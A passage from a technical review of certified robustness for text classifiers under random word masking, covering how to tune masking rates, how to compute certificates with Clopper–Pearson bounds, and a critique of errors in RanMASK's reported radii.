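| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.9%, 3 | 97.7%, 6 | 96.1%, 11 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.7%, 3 | 97.9%, 6 | 95.6%, 10 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 93.1%, 2 | 92.1%, 4 | 90.1%, 7 |

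The spam filter and the detector of unreliable news reach the maximum radius for long texts at both 80% and 90% masking. Their base classifiers are so reliable that only the masking rate limits the radius. Going from 90% to 95% raises the median radius from 6 to 11 for spam and from 6 to 10 for unreliable news, and lowers accuracy by about two points.

On news topics, raising the masking rate from 90% to 95% does not increase the median. The average item has 38 words when we split the text at spaces. At that length, the ceilings at the three rates are 2, 5 and 10, while the medians are 2, 4 and 4. The ceiling doubles between 90% and 95%, but the base classifier then sees only two words of an average item instead of four, and the loss in vote share cancels the gain.

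Film reviews have the smallest radii, although they are about six times as long as the news items. *CERT-ED* points out that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, while a fake news detector uses features from across the whole text. At 90% masking, a typical review still has 23 visible words, but most describe the plot or the actors rather than give the verdict.

At 95% masking, accuracy on IMDB falls to 50.00%. Half of the test reviews are positive and half negative, so a classifier can score 50% by giving every review the same label. The remaining words are enough to do better, since a classifier trained on reviews with 95% of their words deleted instead of masked was right 85.6% of the time. Training on masked copies evidently failed. *CERT-ED* suggests that the many mask symbols in long texts may confuse the base model.

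Certified radii mean little unless they are reported with clean accuracy. A classifier that always gives the same label is useless, but no word substitution can change its output. Every masked copy gets the same vote, so with enough copies every certificate reaches the ceiling. On a balanced test set with two labels, this classifier has 50% certified accuracy for every budget up to the ceiling, which is enough for a large median radius under the usual definition.

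The median of 2 for the failed IMDB run is probably an accident of the calculation. If exactly half of the reviews are wrong and count as 0, the median is the average of 0 and the smallest radius among the correct ones, so that radius would be 4. *CERT-ED* also gives the median number of texts that a certificate covers, as a base-10 logarithm of 9.40. This is half of 18.80, the logarithm of the number of four-word texts that can be written with the paper's assumed vocabulary of 50,265 words. Both medians would fit if the correctly classified review with the smallest radius had only four words. Masking 95% of it leaves 0.2 visible words, which rounds to 0, so all its masked copies are blank and its certificate covers the replacement of all four words.

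*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, reports results for RanMASK at 90% masking on four collections. For three of them, the accuracies match those in *CERT-ED* to the second decimal, so the classifiers are evidently the same and the results are not an independent check. The appendix adds mean radii, counting wrong answers as 0, of 2.33 for film reviews, 5.09 for spam and 4.83 for unreliable news. The appendix table mislabels two datasets. The accuracies of the unprotected classifiers show that the rows labelled SpamAssassin are for IMDB and the second set of rows labelled Yelp is for SpamAssassin.

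In the new collection, Yelp, the classifier predicts a reviewer's rating of one to five stars. Masking 90% of the words lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 57.2%, the largest loss at this rate in either paper. The mean radius was 0.61, and fewer than half of the reviews were certified against even one word substitution. Telling four stars from five depends on small differences in wording that masking easily removes.

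### Text length

Longer texts help masking only if the additional words carry information about the label. Zeng and colleagues grouped the AG News test items by length. At 90% masking, accuracy rose from 80.0% for items of 11 to 20 words to 93.0% for those of 41 to 50, while the unprotected classifier scored 93.1% and 94.0% on the same groups. They attribute the rise to the greater number of topic words in longer items. The number of sentiment words increases much less with sentence length.

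*CERT-ED* shows the opposite trend for film reviews. In the shortest quarter of the IMDB test set, with 92 words on average, masking 90% of the words lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 89.6%. In the longest quarter, with 461 words on average, it lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 81.9%. Masking left the base classifier about 46 words in each copy of a long review and only nine in each copy of a short one, but accuracy still fell more on the long reviews. Long reviews may mix praise and criticism, in which case a random sample of the words can easily suggest the wrong label.

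A fixed masking rate also gives long texts a lower ceiling than they could have. At 90% masking, the ceiling is six words for both a 43-word text and a 4,300-word text. If the program instead kept four words visible regardless of length, the ceiling for a 430-word text would be 68. Whether the classifier could come near that would have to be tested, since four random words from a long article may reveal less about its topic than four from a short summary.

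The proof does not require a fixed masking rate. Substituting words leaves the text's length h unchanged, so any rule that sets the number of visible words k from h alone gives the original and altered texts the same k, and the certificate holds with the Δ for that h and k. Varying the rate is harder with random deletion, because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate, and Huang and colleagues had to derive new bounds for that case. With masking, a defender can use a separate k for each range of lengths without changing the proof.

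In very short texts, rounding k to the nearest whole number can leave no visible words, as with four words at 90% masking. The certificate is then valid but uninformative, because the classifier returns the same label for every text of that length. Requiring at least one visible word prevents this, but the shortest texts remain hard to certify. A two-word text with one visible word has a Δ of one half for a single replacement, so it can never receive a useful certificate. With three words and one visible, a radius of 1 requires a vote share above 0.833.

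### A tuning procedure

Zeng and colleagues leave an efficient search for the masking rate to future work and advise choosing it to suit the application. The ceilings make much of the search unnecessary. A defender can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the radius d that the application needs, for example the number of words that a spammer could alter without spoiling the message.
2. For each candidate rate, calculate k and the ceiling for the text lengths that occur in the data. Exclude the rates whose ceiling is below d for most texts.
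3. Train a base classifier at several of the remaining rates, masking the training texts at the same rate as in later use. If its accuracy is at chance level, suspect the training before blaming the rate.
4. Certify a set of validation texts at each rate and compare certified accuracy at d. If two rates are about equal, take the one with the higher clean accuracy.
5. Measure the final result on test texts that played no part in the choice.

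For news items and a radius of 3, the second step excludes 80% masking, because the ceiling for an average item is 2. In the *CERT-ED* runs, the median was 4 at both 90% and 95%, so both rates certify more than half of the items for three words. 90% is the better choice unless certified accuracy at 3 is higher at 95%, because its clean accuracy is 3.6 points higher. Levine and Feizi broke a tie on MNIST the same way, choosing 45 visible pixels over 40. A spam filter that needs a radius of 8 has to mask more than 90% of the words, for example 95%, because the limit at 90% is six words.

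The fourth step compares masking rates by certified accuracy at d because a rate with a higher median radius can still certify fewer texts at d. This can happen when the rate gives large radii to slightly more than half of the texts and mislabels many of the others.

Validation texts must not come from the base classifier's training set, because certificates for training texts would greatly overstate its robustness on new texts. Levine and Feizi expected that showing a model a different random selection of pixels each time would prevent it from memorising its training images, but their model memorised them anyway. With 75 visible pixels on CIFAR-10, it correctly labelled 99.3% of the masked training images but only 74.1% of the masked test images.

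Training is the slow part. In *CERT-ED*, training on AG News at 90% masking took 105 passes through the data at about eight minutes each, or 14 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Training a model at each of five candidate rates would take about three days.

For deletion, Huang and colleagues avoid this by training one base classifier on texts with random deletion rates between 70% and 99%, and comparing rates without retraining. They group the training texts by length and set a minimum certified accuracy of 75% for most tasks and 40% for Yelp. For each group, they look for the number of visible words that gives the largest radius at which certified accuracy still meets the minimum. Their search starts with a wide range, then repeatedly compares two values inside it and discards part of the range. This works if the radius has a single peak, as it does on MNIST. The whole calibration took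 8 to 12 hours per collection.

The same search should work for masking, and letting k vary needs no new proof there. However, a classifier trained on many rates may do worse at any one of them than a classifier trained for that rate alone. Each group also needs enough texts for a reliable estimate. Huang and colleagues used 50 to 200 texts per group. With 200 texts, a certified accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about three points, so a difference of one or two points between neighbouring rates is no reason to prefer either. They found that the best number of visible words did not always rise with text length, which they attribute to randomness in the estimates.

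## Certifying one text, step by step

Once the defender has settled on a masking rate, certifying a text takes two random batches of masked copies and a short calculation. Cohen and colleagues designed the procedure for noisy images, and Levine and Feizi adopted it for hidden pixels. For text it runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune the base classifier on masked texts, at the masking rate that the later steps will use. Draw new positions every time a text comes up in training.
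2. Split the text at its spaces, count the words (h) and work out how many stay visible (k).
3. Make a first batch of random masked copies, label them all and note the most common label.
4. Set those copies aside and make a fresh batch. Count how many of the new copies get the noted label, and compute from this count a lower bound on the label's vote share.
5. Start with d = 0. Compute the change bound Δ for d and check whether the lower bound minus Δ exceeds one half. If it does, raise d by one and check again.
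6. When the check fails, return the label and the last d that passed. If the check fails at d = 0, abstain.

The first step happens once for all texts. A badly trained base classifier gives small radii or abstentions, but the certificates are still valid because the proof assumes nothing about how the classifier was trained.

A radius of 0 means that the label has more than half of all possible votes on this exact text. An abstention does not establish this. By convention, *CERT-ED* also records a radius of 0 in the rare case where the two batches disagree about the label, although nothing has then been proved about the label it reports.

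The steps above differ from RanMASK's printed procedure in three ways. Zeng and colleagues' loop returns the first d that fails, which is one more than the largest d that passes. It also multiplies Δ by the position factor β, and the steps above omit this factor. Finally, it compares the predicted label with the true one before certifying, which works on a test set but not on incoming messages.

### The lower bound on the vote share

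If 4,750 of 5,000 random copies get the same label, the best estimate of its vote share is 0.95. The true share could be a little lower, so a certificate must use a lower bound, usually the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound (1934). With a permitted error α of 5%, this bound is the share at which 5% of batches would have 4,750 or more agreeing copies. At any lower share, a count that high would be even rarer.

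If m of n copies agree, the bound is the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters m and n − m + 1. Standard statistics libraries compute it in one line. Here the parameters are 4,750 and 251, and the bound is about 0.945. The formula requires independent draws, so the program should choose each copy's positions afresh, even if a set occasionally repeats.

Suppose this text is a news item with 43 words, of which four are visible in each copy. The loop then runs through these values:

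| Replaced words (d) | Δ | Lower bound minus Δ | Above one half? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.945 | yes |
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.852 | yes |
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.765 | yes |
| 3 | 0.259 | 0.685 | yes |
| 4 | 0.334 | 0.611 | yes |
| 5 | 0.402 | 0.543 | yes |
| 6 | 0.465 | 0.480 | no |

The certified radius is 5. It would have been the same with as few as about 4,545 agreeing copies, while a radius of 6 would have required about 4,850.

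### Why the label needs its own batch

The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for a label chosen before the count. If a program picks the most frequent label in a batch and then computes the bound from the same batch, the result is biased towards whichever label came up more often by chance.

Suppose, for example, that two labels each have a true vote share of one half, so no certificate is justified. For a label fixed in advance, the bound wrongly exceeds one half in at most 5% of batches. If the program picks the label that wins that same batch, a chance excess of votes for either label can produce a false certificate, and the risk rises to as much as 10%. The problem nearly disappears when one label has a large majority, because that label wins almost every batch.

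Because the batches are separate, a wrong guess from the first one is harmless. The second batch will usually show that the guessed label has less than half of the votes, and the program will abstain. The first batch can therefore be small. For the 43-word item, a radius of 1 requires a vote share of at least 0.593. Even at that share, with all other votes going to one other label, 100 copies are enough to pick the right label about 96% of the time.

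A program can also use the first batch to choose the size of the second, since the second still consists of new copies. It must not keep adding copies to the second batch until the check passes. It also must not run the whole procedure several times and keep the largest radius, because with ten runs at a 5% risk of error each, the chance that at least one gives a false certificate could reach 40%.

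### What the confidence level covers

The 95% refers to the random draw of masks for one text, not to the share of attacks that fail. Unless the draw was misleading, the certificate holds against every substitution within the radius. With a misleading draw, the stated radius may be too large.

With 1,000 test texts and α at 5%, as many as 50 certificates could be false on average. The number should be much lower, because a bound that is slightly too high makes a certificate false only if it crosses the threshold for another word. If the true share in the example is 0.95, a false radius of 6 would require about 96 more agreeing copies than expected, over six standard deviations. The risk comes close to 5% only for texts whose true share is just below a threshold.

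Cohen and colleagues call their test-set figures "approximate" certified accuracy for this reason. They set α to 0.1% and found the difference from a corrected figure negligible. A defender who wants 95% confidence that all 1,000 certificates hold can divide α by 1,000. In the example, this lowers the bound from 0.945 to about 0.937 and leaves the radius at 5. Such a small α lowers the bound so little here that I see no good reason to publish test-set results at 5% per text.

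An attacker can exploit the remaining error in two ways. Someone who can submit unlimited variants of a message will eventually get a misleading draw, so a public filter needs a small α. And if the program always uses the same known random seed, the attacker can compute the masks in advance and search for a text on which they give a misleading result, so the masks must be unpredictable to whoever wrote the text.

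### The ideal vote and the deployed vote

The certificate applies to the vote over all possible masked copies. A deployed classifier counts votes from only a sample of those copies, so its answer on an altered text can differ from the result of the full vote.

In the example, an attacker who replaces five words could push the right label's share of the vote down to 0.543, and the full vote would still return that label. But if all other votes go to one rival, a vote over 100 copies returns the rival about one time in six. With 1,000 copies this happens about three times in a thousand, and with 5,000 almost never.

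Cohen and colleagues' prediction program abstains unless the top label's lead over the second is statistically significant. With 1,000 copies, two labels and a permitted error of 5%, the winner needs at least 532 votes. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, with a permitted error of 0.1%, the program abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. RanMASK's prediction procedure has no such test and always returns the most common label.

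An attacker can often force an abstention without leaving the certified radius by pushing the vote close to a tie. Levine and Feizi counted this as a successful attack in their experiments. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a lead of some minimum size instead of a bare majority. For masking, that means replacing one half in step 5 with a higher number. With 0.55, the radius in the example drops from 5 to 4, and a vote over 1,000 copies goes wrong less than one time in a thousand, even under the worst permitted attack.

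### How many copies to draw

Published batch sizes vary widely. The last column shows the lower bound that each choice would give if 95% of the second batch agreed.

| Work | First batch | Second batch | α | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.948 |
| Levine and Feizi | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5% | 0.946 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 0.945 |
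| *CERT-ED* | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5% | 0.944 |

For the 43-word item, all four give a radius of 5. Likewise, the median radii did not change when Levine and Feizi repeated their certification of handwritten digits and ImageNet pictures with 100 and 100,000 copies at an α of 0.1%.

Classifying the copies takes most of the computing time. In the *CERT-ED* runs at 90% masking, the 5,000 copies of an AG News item took about 4 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. Longer texts took 13 to 18 seconds each, so certifying all 25,000 film reviews in the IMDB test set takes about 93 hours. Masking does not shorten the input, because a mask symbol replaces each hidden word. Attack programs query the classifier repeatedly, so Zeng and colleagues and *CERT-ED* both reduce the vote to 100 copies when testing against them.

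In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how far the number of copies can be reduced when each one requires running a large generative model. They added Gaussian noise to an image that accompanied a harmful request, and a second model judged whether each reply was harmful, so the vote was between two labels. With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and about half of the radius with 10,000. Certified accuracy was around 10% lower than with 1,000 copies. On four A100 processors, the time fell from 38 seconds to 2.8.

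They conclude that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of samples is enough with minimal loss, but "minimal" understates a loss of half the radius. Their algorithm also picks the label and computes the bound from the same batch, so when the vote is nearly tied, the risk of error can be twice the stated level.

Masking loses much less. With Gaussian noise, the radius keeps growing as the vote share approaches 1, and only a very large batch can show that a share is that high. With masking, the radius is a whole number with a fixed ceiling, so a somewhat lower bound often leaves it unchanged. Here is the 43-word item again, with 95% agreement and an α of 5%:

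| Copies in the second batch | Agreeing copies | Lower bound | Radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 95 | 0.898 | 4 |
| 500 | 475 | 0.931 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 0.945 | 5 |

Using 500 copies does not reduce the text's certified radius, but using 100 reduces it by one word. The result also depends more on chance with 100 copies, since 96 agreeing copies would have given a radius of 5. If the true share of agreeing copies is 0.95, about 43% of batches of 100 give a radius of 5 and most of the others give 4.

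Texts close to a threshold need more copies. If 91% of the copies agree, 5,000 copies give a lower bound of 0.903, just enough for a radius of 5, while 500 give 0.886 and a radius of 4.

Small batches also limit the radius when every copy agrees. The bound from n unanimous copies is α^(1/n), which is 0.970 for 100 copies and 0.994 for 500. The 43-word item needs a bound of 0.965 for its maximum radius of 6, so 84 unanimous copies are enough. A very long text at 80% masking needs a bound of 0.988 for its maximum radius of 3, which takes about 250 unanimous copies. With only 100 copies, the largest radius that can be certified for such a text is 2.

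For masking, 500 copies are a sensible default for routine use and need roughly a tenth of the usual computation. The larger batches are worth the extra computation for published results and for texts near a threshold.

### Faults that break the proof

The proof requires the program to produce identical masked copies of the original and altered texts whenever a mask hides every replaced word. The masked copy therefore must not depend on what the hidden words were. Several common programming choices violate this requirement.

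One mistake is to mask after the language model's tokenizer has split words into pieces. A common word may be a single piece, while a misspelling such as "w0rthwhile" may become four. If the program masks each piece separately, the number of mask symbols reveals something about the hidden word, and an attacker can use this to influence copies that the attack should not affect. The program should replace each whole word with exactly one symbol and then run the tokenizer. *CERT-ED* separates the two steps in this way, splitting the text at spaces for masking and running the model's own tokenizer afterwards.

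Cutting long texts to fit the model can cause the same fault. If the program keeps the first 512 tokens of the full text and then masks, a replacement word that splits into many tokens pushes other words off the end, even in copies that mask the replacement. Cutting after a fixed number of words avoids this. Extra inputs can also cause the fault. For example, if a spam filter also gives the base classifier the number of capital letters in the full message, an attacker can affect every copy at once by changing that number.

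The choice of symbol matters less, as long as it is always the same. Levine and Feizi first gave hidden pixels a code that no colour uses, then replaced it with the average grey. The switch lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on both datasets. The median radius fell from 8 to 7 on handwritten digits and stayed at 7 on CIFAR-10.

A substitute that contains a space, such as "worth while", changes the number of words, so the certificate doesn't cover it. The program must define which characters count as spaces, because programs differ in whether they split words at tabs, line breaks and non-breaking spaces.

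Zeng and colleagues propose counting an inserted word as a replacement for a special blank symbol in the original. This makes the two texts equally long, but the certificate then applies to the original with a blank at the insertion point, so a defender would have to know in advance where the attacker was going to insert the word.

### Masks that depend on the words

The program must also choose positions without looking at the words. A variant of RanMASK deliberately breaks this rule by hiding words more often when a BERT-based language model assigns them low probability.

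Zeng and colleagues introduced the weighting because they used a low masking rate on SST2, a set of film-review sentences. At 30% masking, two replaced words are both visible in about half of the copies (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), which gives the attack a good chance of working. Masking suspicious words more often should lower that share. The weighting made no significant difference on AG News at 90% masking.

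The formula for Δ assumes that every set of k positions is equally likely, so it can be too low when masks are weighted. Suppose each copy of a ten-word text shows one word, which the program chooses with probability proportional to its weight. If all ten weights are 1, each word is visible in 10% of copies, as with uniform masking. If the attacker then replaces one word with another that fits the context so well that its weight is 6, the weights add up to 15 and the new word is visible in 40% of copies. The vote share can therefore move by 0.40, although the uniform formula gives a Δ of 0.10.

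That example keeps the other weights fixed, but a real language model would change them too. An attacker could place an odd word next to the one that decides the label, so that the deciding word looks improbable and the program hides it.

A proof for weighted masks would have to bound how much any permitted substitution can shift the whole distribution of masks, and Zeng and colleagues do not give such a proof. They use the weighting only in tests against attack programs. Their certificates assume uniform masks, so they do not apply when a defender turns the weighting on.

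The certificate remains valid if the masking favors certain positions, as long as the rule depends only on position and text length. For example, a program might show words from the first sentence more often. Masked copies of the original and altered texts still match when they hide all the replaced words, and Δ becomes the probability of showing at least one of the d positions most likely to be shown.

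### When the text may already be altered

A deployed filter often has to certify a message that someone may already have altered. The same six steps apply. Because Hamming distance is symmetric, the certificate also covers the original message if it is within the certified radius of the received one.

*CERT-ED* illustrates this with a spam message to which an attack program added two words. The classifier labels the altered message as spam with a certified radius of 3. The original is two edits away, so the classifier must also label it as spam. That certificate comes from random deletion, which covers insertions, but a masking certificate works the same way for substitutions.

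The defender picks the largest number of replacements to guard against, say two, and accepts a label automatically only if the received text has a radius of at least two. Other texts go to a person or a slower check. An abstention or a small radius doesn't prove tampering, since many unaltered texts also have close votes.

The original text needs a higher vote share for this use than for a certificate computed before the attack. In the example, the unaltered news item has a radius of 5. Five replacements cannot change its label, but they may lower the vote share to 0.543, which gives the received text a radius of 0. The filter's label is then correct, but the radius is too small to show that the attack did not change it.

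For a text to be guaranteed to pass the check after d replacements, the original needs a vote share above one half plus 2Δ. One Δ covers the changes the attacker has already made, and the other covers the changes the filter must rule out. With a share of 0.945, the text is guaranteed to pass a check for two words, since 0.945 − 2 × 0.179 = 0.586, which is above one half. For three words, 2Δ is 0.519, so no 43-word text at this masking rate is guaranteed to pass, even with a unanimous vote.

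## Checking a reported certificate

Anyone can check much of a published certificate without the classifier, because the change bound Δ depends only on the text length, the number of retained words and the claimed radius. For RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half of their test texts against five replaced words on AG News and two on SST2. Both figures are probably too high because of the value the procedure uses for the position factor β and, separately, the number its final loop returns.

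### What the position factor adds

The standard certificate pessimistically assumes that all exposed copies (those that show at least one replaced word) got the predicted label before the attack and that none get it afterwards. The second assumption is unavoidable when the attacker may use any words. The first is avoidable because it concerns only the original text, which the defender has. If 80% of the exposed copies got the label before the attack, the attack can remove only those votes.

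The main theorem in RanMASK uses this fact. It replaces Δ with βΔ:

p(x) − p(x′) ≤ βΔ.

Here β is the label's vote share among the masked copies of the original text that show at least one attacked position. The theorem is correct. The product βΔ is the probability that a random copy shows an attacked position and gets the label, so p − βΔ is the probability that a copy gets the label and hides every attacked position. The attacker cannot change these copies' votes, so the label stays the same if they make up more than half of the total. Because β is at most 1, the refined bound is never worse than the plain one.

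β depends on the set of positions, but a certificate has to hold for whichever set the attacker picks. It must therefore be computed with the β of the worst set.

Zeng and colleagues also expect too much from the refinement when they write that β is "far less than 1 by its definition". The definition allows β to equal 1. When 95% of all copies of a text get the label, β is typically about 0.95, so the refinement can help only a little in the texts with the largest radii.

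### Why the estimate always equals the vote share

To estimate β, Zeng and colleagues draw 200 random sets of positions that an attacker might change. For each set, they draw 10,000 masked copies, discard those that show none of the positions, and compute the fraction of the rest that receive the label. Then they average the 200 results.

They compared this average with the ordinary vote share p using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when they coincide. With enough replaced positions, the divergence stayed below 0.000025 on AG News and 0.0000175 on SST2 at every masking rate they tested. They concluded that p approximates β well and used p in place of β in all their experiments.

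But the average equals p for every classifier, good or bad. To see why, draw a masked copy at random and, separately, draw d positions at random for the attacker. Every copy shows exactly k words, so the chance that at least one of the d positions is visible is Δ, whichever copy came up. Learning that a copy is exposed therefore tells us nothing about which copy it is, or about its label. The label's share among exposed copies is the same as its share among all copies:

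average β = pΔ / Δ = p.

Every set of d positions exposes the same number of copies, so the program gets the same result by averaging the sets one by one as it would by pooling their copies.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the agreement between β and p to the number of replaced words. As that number grows, more copies show at least one of them, and β approaches p. This is true for each single set of positions, but the average of β over the sets equals p exactly, whether one word is replaced or ten. The small differences they measured can therefore only be sampling noise, and they would have found the same agreement with a classifier that reads only one word.

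The experiment therefore supports β = p only on average, and only for an attacker who chooses positions at random. Real attacks such as TextFooler target the most influential words.

### A certificate that fails

A ten-word text with three words visible in each copy has 120 possible copies. One word, w, is visible in 36 of them. Suppose the base classifier is right on all 36, and on 54 of the 84 copies that hide w.

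| Copies | Number | Right before the attack | Right after the worst replacement of w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show w | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Hide w | 84 | 54 | 54 |
| All | 120 | 90 | 54 |

The vote share is 90/120, or 0.75, and Δ for one replaced word is 0.30. With β = p, the test gives

0.75 − 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.525,

which is above one half, so the procedure certifies the text against any single replacement. Yet replacing w can cut the vote share to 54/120, or 0.45. If the other 66 votes all go to one rival label, that label wins.

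The true β for w is 1, and with that value the test gives 0.45 and correctly rejects the certificate. β averages 0.722 over the other nine words, so the average over all ten is still 0.75. An estimate from random positions would have returned that average and would not have revealed the error.

This classifier behaves like an ordinary sentiment model applied to a sentence with one strong word, such as "worthwhile". It is always right when the word is visible and right 64% of the time otherwise.

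Setting β = p can also produce a false certificate for a longer text. In the 43-word sports item constructed earlier to show that the plain bound is tight, "sports" had 96% of the votes, and replacing six words reduced its share to 49.5%. With β = p, the test for six words gives 0.96 × 0.535 = 0.514, which is above 0.5, so the procedure would certify the item against an attack that succeeds.

### What a sound value would need

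A valid β must be an upper bound that holds for every choice of d positions at once. With six replaced words in a 43-word text, there are 6,096,454 such choices.

We can use one sample of copies to estimate, for every set of six positions, the share of copies that hide the whole set and get the label, but this gains little. If we divide a permitted error of 5% among six million sets, each estimate from 5,000 copies has a margin of about four percentage points. Suppose that 95% of the copies get the label and the votes against it are spread evenly. Each share is then about 0.508. Subtracting the margin leaves about 0.465, which is worse than the 0.480 that the plain bound gives with the same number of copies.

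For a short text with few visible words, a program could label every possible copy instead. At the speed of the *CERT-ED* runs, labeling the 123,410 copies of a 43-word item would take under two minutes. The program would then search for the six positions whose copies account for the most votes for the label.

With a 95% vote share, about 6,170 copies vote against the label. A radius of 6 allows at most 4,339 of these to hide all six positions the attacker picks, so at least 1,831 must show one or more of them, whichever six are picked. For the average set of six, about 2,870 do. The text would therefore qualify unless some set falls far below the average. This certificate would need no confidence level because it involves no sampling. A 231-word film review with 23 visible words has far too many copies to label, so β = 1 is the practical choice.

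RanMASK's procedure also has a smaller statistical fault. It uses a cautious lower bound for p but computes β from the raw count. Because β multiplies the amount we subtract, a cautious calculation would need an upper bound there.

The paper's worked examples mix the two versions of the test. For a three-word text with one word visible, Zeng and colleagues require a vote share above 0.83 to certify one replacement, the threshold with β = 1. For a five-word text with one word visible, they require 0.62, the threshold with β = p. With β = 1, the threshold would be 0.70.

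### Printed radii above the ceiling

Some of the printed radii are impossible for any classifier, so an inflated β cannot be the only problem. The radius cannot exceed the largest d for which Δ is below one half. This limit holds even when β is set to p, because p − pΔ is at most 1 − Δ.

The table compares the printed medians for AG News with the ceiling for an item of average length. The last column gives the medians from the *CERT-ED* rerun, which covered three of the rates.

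| Masking rate | Printed median | Ceiling, 43 words | Printed minus one | Rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 50% | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| 65% | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| 70% | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | 2 | |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 85% | 4 | 4 | 3 | |
| 90% | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 95% | 5 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

The ceiling for 43 words is not enough to check every row, because the test items vary in length. Length doesn't matter for the first row, since no text can have a radius of 1 at 40% masking. At rates from 60% to 75%, no item longer than 30 words can reach the printed median, and 83% of the test items are longer than that. Rounding can matter at 80%, where some lengths, such as 42 words, have a ceiling of 3.

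On SST2, the printed median radius is 1 at every masking rate from 20% to 60%, and 2 at 70% and 80%. But at 20%, 30% and 40%, the radius can only be 0.

### The loop that returns the radius

RanMASK's printed certification procedure ends with a loop much like the standard one. It raises d by one after each check that passes, and when a check fails, it returns the current d.

On this reading, the procedure returns the first d that fails the check, although the certified radius is the last d that passed. In the accompanying prose, too, the process continues until the check fails and then returns d as the maximum certified robustness.

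This explains the impossible values of 1. Δ is 0 when d is 0, so the check passes for any text whose label has a proven majority. The loop then moves to d = 1, where the check fails, and returns 1. At low masking rates, a printed radius of 1 therefore means a true radius of 0.

The loop header and the line inside the loop both advance d, but the program probably does not do both. If it did, it would test only even numbers and return only even radii, whereas the printed medians of 1, 3 and 5 are odd.

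The *CERT-ED* rerun fits the simpler reading. Its medians are exactly one lower than the originals at all three rates, even though its classifiers were more accurate at each rate. *CERT-ED* also reports results at lower rates for deletion, whose ceiling is the same as masking's in very long texts. On all five datasets, the median radius was 0 at 50% deletion and 1 at both 60% and 70%. These medians equal the ceilings and are one less than those RanMASK reports for AG News.

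The extra word may also have affected the choice of masking rates. For their tests against attack programs, Zeng and colleagues chose the rate with the highest median radius on validation texts, which was 30% for film reviews and 15% for SNLI, a set of sentence pairs used to test whether a classifier can tell if one sentence follows from the other. Neither rate can certify a text against even one replaced word. If a procedure reports a radius of 1 when the correct radius is 0, a rate with no guarantee looks as good as one with a real radius of 0, and nearly as good as one with a real radius of 1.

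### One count, three radii

The 43-word news item with four visible words shows how the two faults add up. If 4,750 of 5,000 copies again agree, the lower bound on the vote share is 0.945. The last two columns give that bound minus Δ or βΔ.

| Replaced words (d) | Δ | With β = 1 | With β = p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.334 | 0.611 | 0.628 |
| 5 | 0.402 | 0.543 | 0.563 |
| 6 | 0.465 | 0.480 | 0.503 |
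| 7 | 0.523 | 0.422 | 0.448 |

With β = 1, the radius is 5, as before. With β = p, six substitutions narrowly pass the test. The printed loop then tries seven, which fails, but it still returns 7. That answer is wrong because the radius for this item could not exceed 6 even if every masked copy had agreed.

Using p for β is often enough to add a whole word to the certificate. The next table gives the vote share each version requires for the same item, ignoring sampling error.

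| Radius | Share needed with β = 1 | Share needed with β = p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.593 | 0.551 |
| 2 | 0.679 | 0.609 |
| 3 | 0.759 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.834 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.902 | 0.836 |
| 6 | 0.965 | 0.934 |

With β = p, a radius of 5 requires almost the same share as a radius of 4 does under the sound test. The same holds for 4 compared with 3, and for 3 compared with 2.

### What remains of five and two words

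Correcting only the loop lowers the best median from five words to four on AG News and from two words to one on SST2.

Correcting β as well could lower them further. If the program behind the tables followed both printed steps, a 43-word item with a printed radius of 5 passed the test at four words and failed at five, so its vote share was between about 0.75 and 0.84. In most of that range, the sound radius is 3. A typical SST2 sentence has 19 words, four of them visible at 80% masking. A radius of 1 then requires a vote share above 0.711 with β = 1, but only 0.633 with β = p, so the sound median for SST2 could be one word or none.

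The rerun's median of four words on AG News is good evidence if the rerun used the plain bound. The same group's earlier *RS-Del* states the masking certificate without β, which suggests that the rerun did use the plain bound. If it used β = p, the sound median would be 3 or 4. I take four as the best current figure for RanMASK on AG News, and treat the SST2 figure as at most one until someone certifies that dataset again.

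The program Zeng and colleagues ran may not have contained the loop as printed. They say that at 5% masking the number of words an attacker may change is "very close to 0", whereas the printed loop would return 1 for most texts. Their 2021 preprint gives the address of their code, and checking the loop there could settle the question. The preprint and the journal version print the same loop and radii, and no erratum or published criticism seems to address them.

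The correction also weakens a comparison with images. Zeng and colleagues note that five words are 11.6% of an average news item, while Levine and Feizi's eight pixels are only 1% of a handwritten digit, and they attribute the difference to β. Most of the difference comes from input length, since a ceiling that hardly depends on length is a much larger percentage of 43 words than of 784 pixels. A certificate for four words, which doesn't need β, would still cover 9.3% of the news item.

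### Two methods that built on the certificate

Later methods, such as *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024), have reused these steps. *MaskPure* masks random words, fills the gaps with a language model and classifies the completed copies. We can treat the language model and the classifier together as one base classifier that receives a masked copy and returns a label, so the plain bound applies unchanged. *MaskPure* instead adapts the version of the bound with β and, like RanMASK, sets β to the vote share.

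Their certificates for AG News go up to 70% masking:

| Masking rate | Accuracy | Printed median | Ceiling, 43 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 96.0% | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
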